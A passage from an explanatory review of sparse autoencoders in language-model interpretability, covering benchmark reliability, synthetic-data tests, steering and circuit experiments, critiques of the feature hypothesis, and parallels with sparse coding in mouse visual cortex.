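Next, Chanin tracked scores during training. With 500 latents deleted, both SCR and TPP declined as training continued, although an autoencoder should not score worse the longer it trains. He also trained four versions of a Matryoshka autoencoder that differed in one setting, three times each. Only seven of 34 scores could be used to distinguish the versions with any confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the others, a different version scored best in each of the three repetitions. Much published progress consists of comparisons between designs with differences about this small, often with one run per design.

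The last test used 35 autoencoders trained on the artificial activations of *SynthSAEBench*, whose true features are known. The aim was to see whether autoencoders with dictionaries closer to the true features also scored better. For sparse probing of features the autoencoders could be expected to learn, the rank correlation between score and closeness was 0.48 to 0.87, which is fairly good. But the scores bunched together near the maximum. With 16 latents, accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every autoencoder, while the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

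TPP scores at the usual setting had a correlation of −0.03 with dictionary quality. For SCR, the correlation was 0.65 with ten latents deleted but −0.64 with 500 deleted, where better dictionaries tended to get worse scores. Even with ten deleted, a perfect dictionary made from the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

Chanin advises against using SCR and TPP. Matryoshka autoencoders led on five measures in *SAEBench*, including these two, so the evidence for that design now comes from the other three. The most reliable measure in the audit was a newer form of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin could not check automated interpretability against the truth, because artificial features have no meaning for a language model to describe.

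### When the true features are known

Artificial data also allows a direct test of the autoencoders. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, autoencoders found mostly the common features. The researchers set the number of latents and the L0 (20) to the correct values. All four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three types recovered 7 to 9%.

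Part of this discrepancy comes from how the data was made. The features' frequencies ranged from about one in 16 to one in 300,000, evenly spread on a logarithmic scale. The most common 8% of features therefore account for about 55% of occurrences. An autoencoder that learned only those features would explain roughly half of the variance.

The simpler version of the test, in which every feature was equally common, gave a more worrying result. BatchTopK still explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the 3,200 true features had a close match in its dictionary. TopK found 99.9% of them. The task was hard, since the compressed sensing formula gives 20 × ln(3,200/20), or about 101 dimensions with the constant set to 1, and the data had 100. TopK's success shows that it was still possible. Korznikov and colleagues think a strict limit on the number of active features for every input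 leaves less room for alternative solutions. This advantage may not carry over to language models, since on real activations the partly random versions of TopK were about as competitive as those of the other types.

Board games are a middle ground between artificial data and language. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two small transformers trained only on lists of moves, one for chess and one for Othello. Neither receives the board position as input, but earlier work had shown that linear probes can read it from the activations. The chess model also picks a legal move 99.8% of the time, which would be hard without keeping track of the pieces. This gives researchers a ready-made list of things the model very probably represents, such as "a knight on f3". The list for chess has 768 entries, one for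 each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares.

One of their two measures, coverage, finds the latent that best detects each entry and averages the F1 scores of these latents. The other, board reconstruction, takes every latent that correctly indicates some entry at least 95% of the time it fires, and measures how much of the board one can fill in by combining them.

The two measures can differ a lot for the same dictionary. Suppose no single latent fires whenever a knight is on f3, but several each fire for that knight in a particular common arrangement of pieces. If the best of these latents fires only when a knight is on f3 and catches 30% of those cases, its F1 is just 0.46. Together, the latents might still locate the knight almost every time. Low coverage can therefore mean that the dictionary divides up the board differently from the researchers' list. Karvonen and colleagues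 acknowledge that both measures depend on their preconceptions.

The best chess dictionaries had far lower coverage than linear probes trained on labelled positions. A linear map could read the information from the activations, but the autoencoders had no dedicated latents for most of it. However, random networks fail this test. Heap and colleagues note that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from the trained chess model than from one with random weights. A network has to compute a knight's position after several moves, whereas even a random network can pass along a word that is already in its input.

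### Simple methods as competitors

Researchers can test whether a sparse autoencoder is useful for a practical task without knowing the model's true features, by comparing it with other methods for the same task. The results of these comparisons have mostly been disappointing.

In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested classifiers built on an autoencoder's latents. According to Chanin's summary, these classifiers did worse than plain logistic regression on the activations when labelled examples were scarce, when some labels were wrong, and when the test data differed from the training data. A small set of meaningful latents might have been expected to help in these conditions. A team at Google DeepMind reported similar results on a safety-related task the same year and gave autoencoder research a lower priority.

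*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, compared ways of making a model include a given concept in its answers. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept, and the benchmark takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a zero on any of the three gives zero, so a method can't succeed by repeating the concept in broken sentences. Adding the difference between the average activations with and without the concept worked better than using a sparse autoencoder latent, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked better still.

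In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebutted this result in *Steering LLMs?*. They suspected that the latents had done badly because their automatically written descriptions were poor, so they instead matched latents with concepts using Stack Exchange posts and the tags that users had given them. For example, they labelled a latent "baseball" if the share of a post's tokens on which it fired predicted that tag well. They also chose a separate strength for each latent, whereas *AxBench* had used one for all. With these changes, the latents came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, but still did worse than prompting.

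This is good evidence that *AxBench* underrated the directions in the dictionary. But the improved method filters out latents that seem unlikely to affect the output and then keeps only the 50 best matches between latents and tags, so its results reflect carefully chosen latents rather than typical ones. It also needs labelled examples of the concept, and someone who has those can train a probe or compute a difference of averages without a dictionary.

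The main attraction of a dictionary has always been that it might reveal concepts nobody had thought to look for. Benchmarks built on labelled concepts can't measure this, because someone has to think of a concept before labelling it. A dictionary could do worse than other methods on all of these benchmarks and still be useful for finding new concepts, but its supporters would then need to show discoveries that the other methods had missed.

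## Does the network use the recovered directions?

A dictionary might reveal a concept that nobody had thought to look for but that the network doesn't use. "The network represents this property" can mean any of four things, none of which guarantees the next: an observer can read the property from the activations, one particular direction matches it, changing the activation along that direction changes the network's behaviour, or the network itself uses that direction when it processes ordinary inputs.

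### How the four claims come apart

Suppose an activation contains two numbers, a and b. The number a is 1 if a question is in French, b is 1 if the user wants the answer in French, and each is otherwise 0. Together they determine whether exactly one of them is 1, but no direction matches that property. It holds at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and fails at (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both pairs of points have the same average, so no weighted sum of a and b can separate one pair from the other.

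"The question is in French" does have a direction, the axis of a. What happens when someone changes a depends on the next layer. Here are three networks that differ only in how they compute s, the score they give to French words:

| Formula for s | s on French text | After setting a to 0 | After setting a to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 × a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(a − 5) | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| ReLU(a) | 1 | 0 | 10 |

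In the first network, the direction matches the property perfectly, but changing it has no effect on the output. In the second, a large increase in the direction's coefficient, a, makes French words more likely, but a never exceeds 1 on real text, which is too small to have this effect, so the network never uses the direction. Only the third network uses the direction without intervention.

Removing a direction is therefore a better test of use than boosting it, though it can also mislead. If *s* were the larger of *a* and a duplicate of *a* stored elsewhere, removing only *a* would change nothing, even though the network uses *a*.

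Shi and colleagues use a finer scale of six levels. Few results about sparse autoencoders reach the top level, which requires an account of the computation that correctly predicts the effects of interventions it wasn't fitted to.

### Steering Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues ran the best-known interventions in 2024, fixing the coefficients of single latents while Claude 3 Sonnet produced its answers. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its highest natural value, the model described itself as the bridge.

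A latent for errors in code is more informative. It fired on a misspelt variable name in three programming languages and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. When Templeton and colleagues set it to three times its maximum on correct code, the model produced a false error message. When they set it to minus five times its maximum on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the bug.

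Another latent fired on functions that add numbers, including those that add only by calling another function. With this latent set to five times its maximum activation, the model gave 3 as the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

These results are unlikely to be accidents, because the descriptions came from the texts that activate each latent, and the changes in behaviour matched those descriptions. But most of the results support only the third claim. Ten times the maximum is well outside the natural range, like a = 10 in the table, and a ReLU encoder can never produce a negative coefficient. The addition latent also provides some evidence for the fourth claim, because it was estimated to be among the ten most influential latents when the model processed ordinary code that used an addition function. Templeton and colleagues concede that they had no rigorous way to check whether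 their latents capture the model's computations.

### Circuits built from latents

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, looked for the latents that a model needs for a task on ordinary sentences. They trained autoencoders throughout Pythia-70M and studied how it makes verbs agree with their subjects. For pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", they measured the model's preference m for one verb form over the other. A latent's effect is the change in m when its coefficient is replaced with its value from the other input in the pair. Running the model again for every latent would take too long, so they estimated each effect by multiplying the change in the coefficient by the gradient of m with respect to that coefficient.

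The latents with the largest effects form a circuit C. To test it, Marks and colleagues set everything outside C to its average value and computed

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with everything set to its average. If the full model prefers the right verb by 4, the averaged model by 0 and the circuit by 3, the score is 0.75.

Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. Removing a few of the latents destroyed the performance even with all the reconstruction errors left in place, so the model depends on the information in these latents.

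However, the latents aren't sufficient. The circuits could also include error nodes like those in circuit tracing. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited any circuit's maximum performance. Removing those for attention and feed-forward outputs had less effect.

Marks and colleagues also described how one circuit works. For sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the clause boundary, and others promote the matching verb form. This algorithm is plausible, but the 86-node circuit it describes scored only 0.21.

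Later work changed the comparison with neurons. Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any single entry of a layer's output or of the residual stream. But a feed-forward layer applies its non-linear function to its neurons and then mixes them with a matrix, so the entries of its output have no special status. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the neurons before this mixing, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller on the same four kinds of sentence in Llama 3.1 8B. Estimating each neuron's effect more accurately closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders, and about 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect scores.

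Neurons are part of the model, so using them as the units of analysis also leaves no reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues studied a circuit that names the capital of the state containing a given city. They found small sets of neurons that represent the state, which is the intermediate step, and could change the answer by changing those neurons.

A short list of latents is therefore no longer evidence that latents suit the model's computation better than neurons do, though latents may still be easier to interpret. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found randomly chosen latents significantly more interpretable than randomly chosen neurons. Of the latents they sampled, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer.

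### Changing one fact at a time

Control over a model is more convincing if it takes few changes and leaves everything else unchanged. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) tested this on a task that other researchers had already traced through GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". Three facts determine the sentence's structure: the recipient's name, the giver's name, and which name comes first.

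They began with a dictionary made from labelled examples. The vector for "the recipient is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus the overall average. Each activation is then approximately

overall average + recipient vector + giver vector + order vector

Researchers edited a fact by subtracting one vector from the model's activation and adding another. More than 80% of the time, the model's answer matched the one it gave when they replaced the whole activation with one from a sentence where the new fact was true.

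For sparse autoencoders, a search chose which latents to add or remove to bring the activation closest to the other sentence's. With autoencoders trained on such sentences, altering two to six latents could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the recipient. When Makelov and colleagues froze the dictionary at random directions and trained the rest in the same way, control was much worse. Learning the directions clearly helped here, whereas in several of the benchmarks partly random dictionaries did almost as well.

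Autoencoders trained on general web text, which is what researchers normally use, did no better than the ones with random directions, and often needed changes to 32 or more latents. The comparison is a little unfair to them, since the random dictionaries had encoders trained on exactly this task, and Makelov and colleagues hadn't tuned any of the autoencoders exhaustively.

One attention head also showed how the training objective can miss something the model uses. Removing either the recipient's name or the giver's name from this head's input changed the model's preference by about the same amount, but the autoencoders found latents for many recipients and few givers. The givers' vectors were slightly shorter, and shrinking the recipients' vectors made more giver latents appear. As with the Jacobian lens, the information the model uses doesn't always account for the most variance.

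### What single latents do

If a latent has one fixed effect, removing it should change the output in the same way wherever it fires. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in Gemma 2 2B. They removed a latent in up to 64 contexts, recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed, and compared the directions of those changes.

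Consistent effects were very rare. Among latents associated with facts about cities and countries, the changes shared a single direction for 5 of 7,715 latents in a ReLU autoencoder, 14 of 1,167 in a TopK one and 6 of 1,750 in a Matryoshka one. Between 14% and 36% showed looser structure in a few dimensions. The exact counts depend on the thresholds, and many latents fit none of the categories.

Removing a latent always subtracts the same direction from the activation, so the variation comes from later layers. Some tasks require this variation. A latent that helps the model copy a word should favour "apple" in one text and "car" in another. In one such task, the model had to find a pair of words in its input and give the label the prompt had assigned to them. Removing nine latents together cut its accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine random latents with similar activity left it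 at 93.6% on average. The model can therefore depend on latents that have no consistent effect, even though they may work poorly for steering.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, start from the model's weights instead of from examples of text. They multiply a latent's encoder row by the vectors with which the model first represents each token, which shows which tokens should activate the latent. Multiplying its dictionary element by the weights of the model's last step shows which tokens it should promote. About 24% of latents in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B promote a coherent group of tokens, such as different forms of one word. (These shares depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng set at the medians for a single layer.)

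They then removed such latents in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In 88 to 100% of comparisons, this changed the predicted token's score more than removing a control latent of matched strength from the same position. Each test used the text on which the latent fired most strongly, so typical effects are probably smaller. A latent can also matter without favouring any token, by changing which other tokens a position draws information from. Liu and Deng checked for this by combining the latent's dictionary element with the next layer's attention weights.

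The simplest latents to check are those that respond to one word. Cho, Wu and colleagues removed such latents at every layer of several models in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026). In 178 of 208 combinations of layer and dictionary, removing a latent lowered the score of its word significantly more than removing control latents did. Removing latents in early layers mainly disturbed later layers, while removing them in late layers changed the output directly.

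"Necessary" is a strong word for some of these effects. More than half of the latents represented ordinary nouns, and removing one lowered its noun's score by 0.063 on average. If the other scores stay the same, that reduces the noun's odds by about 6%.

The effects also depended on the dictionary. With Llama Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Llama models, the word's rank in a readout at the same layer stayed within twice its old value after removal for 96 to 98% of latents, which suggests that other directions carried the same information. The figure was 62 to 71% for Gemma Scope on two Gemma 2 models. Both the language models and the autoencoders differ here, so this comparison can't separate their effects. But Cho and colleagues compared latents for the same words in two dictionaries of the same Gemma model, and the effects of removing them on later layers differed between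 the dictionaries. At least part of a latent's causal role therefore comes from how researchers trained the autoencoder.

### Matching directions on silent latents

A sparse autoencoder can learn the right direction for a feature and still fail to detect the feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a toy network to store 32 known features in eight dimensions. The network kept 22 of them, and a good TopK autoencoder had a dictionary element close to each of the 22. For two features, the cosine similarity between the element and the feature's direction was above 0.999, but the matching latent never fired when the feature was present.

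The earlier two-feature code, x = f₁ − f₂, explains why. One dictionary element can represent both features if its coefficient can be positive or negative. A ReLU encoder rules out negative coefficients, so the latent activates for f₁ but never for f₂. The usual matching score ignores the sign of the similarity, so it counts both features as found. Manually setting the coefficient to a negative value produces f₂ in the output, so someone could steer the network with this latent but not use it to monitor f₂.

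In a deliberately poor autoencoder, 3 of 18 matched features had silent latents. (The abstract's figure of up to 77% counts every closest match, and all but one of the silent ones were too weak to pass the test.) A score that took the sign into account would have rejected the two nearly perfect matches, so the score is part of the problem. Bal also examined an autoencoder for GPT-2, where only seven of 83 concepts had a good match and one of the seven latents was silent. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is in language models. The network in the toy experiment used both features of each pair, so a silent latent is evidence about the encoder rather than the network.

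### Methods that target the computation

The training objective of a sparse autoencoder doesn't depend on what the network goes on to compute. Transcoders, which replaced feed-forward layers in circuit tracing, have nearly the same form, but they are trained to predict a layer's output y from its input x instead of reconstructing x. If ŷ is the prediction, training minimises ‖y − ŷ‖² plus a sparsity penalty on the coefficients z.

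This makes connections between layers easier to follow. Suppose latent i has dictionary element dᵢ and latent j, in a later layer, has encoder row wⱼ. Leaving aside the rescaling between layers, latent i adds zᵢ(wⱼ·dᵢ) to the score of latent j through the residual stream. The factor wⱼ·dᵢ is the same for every input. Two ordinary autoencoders at successive points in the residual stream have a non-linear layer between them, so no fixed weight describes the whole connection.

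A transcoder can still match a layer's outputs using a different computation. Suppose a layer multiplies two numbers, y = ab, and both are always 0 or 1 in the training data. A transcoder with one latent can compute ReLU(a + b − 1) instead, which agrees in all four cases. If a researcher sets both numbers to ½, the layer gives 0.25 and the transcoder gives 0. An explanation based on the transcoder would correctly predict the layer's output on every normal input, but not under this intervention.

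Parameter decomposition avoids a substitute altogether by splitting the network's own weights. In a version that Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey proposed in 2025, each weight matrix is a sum of simple matrices,

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where vᵢ is the direction that component i reads and uᵢ the direction it writes. Training requires the components to add up to the original weights. It also requires that, on any given input, most of them can shrink or disappear without changing the network's output.

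The second requirement selects among possible decompositions, as sparsity does in sparse coding. For example, a two-by-two identity matrix passes its input on unchanged. If its inputs always lie along (1, 0) or (0, 1), splitting the matrix into one component for each of those directions means that each input needs only one component. Splitting it along (1, 1) and (1, −1) instead means that every input needs both. Both splits add up to the same matrix, so the first meets the requirement better only because of where the inputs lie.

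If the weights consist of a limited number of parts, the number of components in use should level off as researchers allow more. Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, usually use extra latents when they are available. A stable count would be only preliminary evidence of a limited number of parts, because the components can change while the count stays the same, and the count may depend on how strongly training discourages extra components.

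### Are features real units?

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They called their position agnostic, although finding similar features in different models suggested to them that features exist beyond any single model. They also worried that iterative methods could be "too strong", which makes sense only if a researcher could extract features that the model cannot use.

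One proposal for AI safety is to list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous. This works only if each part of the model's knowledge and goals has its own direction with a readable meaning. Critics call this assumption the strong feature hypothesis. They accept the weaker hypothesis that models store many properties as directions, and think the evidence for it is good.

Their main objection is that a system can act on something without storing it anywhere. A chess program may prefer a move because it searched thousands of continuations, and it stores its choice without having to store the reason. A system may also store variables that mean nothing outside the computation, such as a count of how often a step has run. If a direction encoded such a variable, looking at the texts that activate it would hardly reveal its purpose. A direction may also play different roles in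 different circuits, as the varying effects that Hoang and colleagues measured also suggest.

These arguments count against claims to have listed all of a network's features, but not against findings about individual latents. If removing a latent reliably breaks subject–verb agreement, that remains true even if half of the model's knowledge isn't represented by any direction.

Latents can be useful whether or not they are the network's units. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then read descriptions of the latents the classifier relied on and removed those unrelated to profession. On balanced data, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and accuracy on the worst-performing combination of gender and profession rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. The method needed no examples of male nurses or female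 professors because the latents separated gender from profession well enough.

How much this dispute matters depends on how the latents are used. Monitoring for a topic only requires a latent that fires reliably when the topic appears, and steering only requires a predictable effect. Showing that a model can't reach an answer by another route requires the fourth claim to be true, and also requires knowing what the reconstruction error contributes.

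### What reads the neurons in V1?

In the sparse coding theory of V1, a coefficient is the activity of a neuron, and that neuron exists whether or not the theory is right. Which other cells use its activity, and how, is an open question.

Two teams came close to testing this in 2019 by stimulating chosen neurons in the visual cortex of mice. They made the neurons sensitive to light and aimed a laser at individual cells. James Marshel and colleagues first trained mice to respond differently to striped patterns at two orientations, then stimulated cells tuned to one orientation. Once they activated enough of these cells, many others with similar tuning also became active, and the mice responded as they would to the matching pattern. In a deeper layer of the cortex, smaller groups of cells were as effective as larger groups nearer the surface.

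Luis Carrillo-Reid and colleagues looked for cells that could set off a group of neurons that usually fire together. Stimulating only two such cells improved the animals' performance on a visual task and could trigger the correct response even when the screen was blank. Activating cells that weren't selective for the relevant pattern made performance worse.

These experiments resemble steering, but they give better evidence that the brain uses the activity in normal vision, because the activity that followed stimulation in Marshel's experiment looked like the response to a real pattern. They don't test sparse coding specifically, because independent component analysis also predicts cells tuned to orientation, and any theory in which later areas read such cells would predict the behaviour. The stimulated cells also activated others, so the mice may have responded to the whole group's activity,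 and the contribution of a single coefficient remains unknown.

Neither experiment tested the competition between cells that distinguishes sparse coding from a simple set of filters. In the two-pixel example, the cell for d₁ is silent on the patch (3, 4) because d₃ already accounts for the part of the patch that d₁ would represent. If later areas rely on that silence, forcing the cell to fire while the animal looks at such a patch should change what the animal sees. Sparse coding doesn't predict exactly how, because its objective specifies how to find the coefficients but not what other cells do with them.
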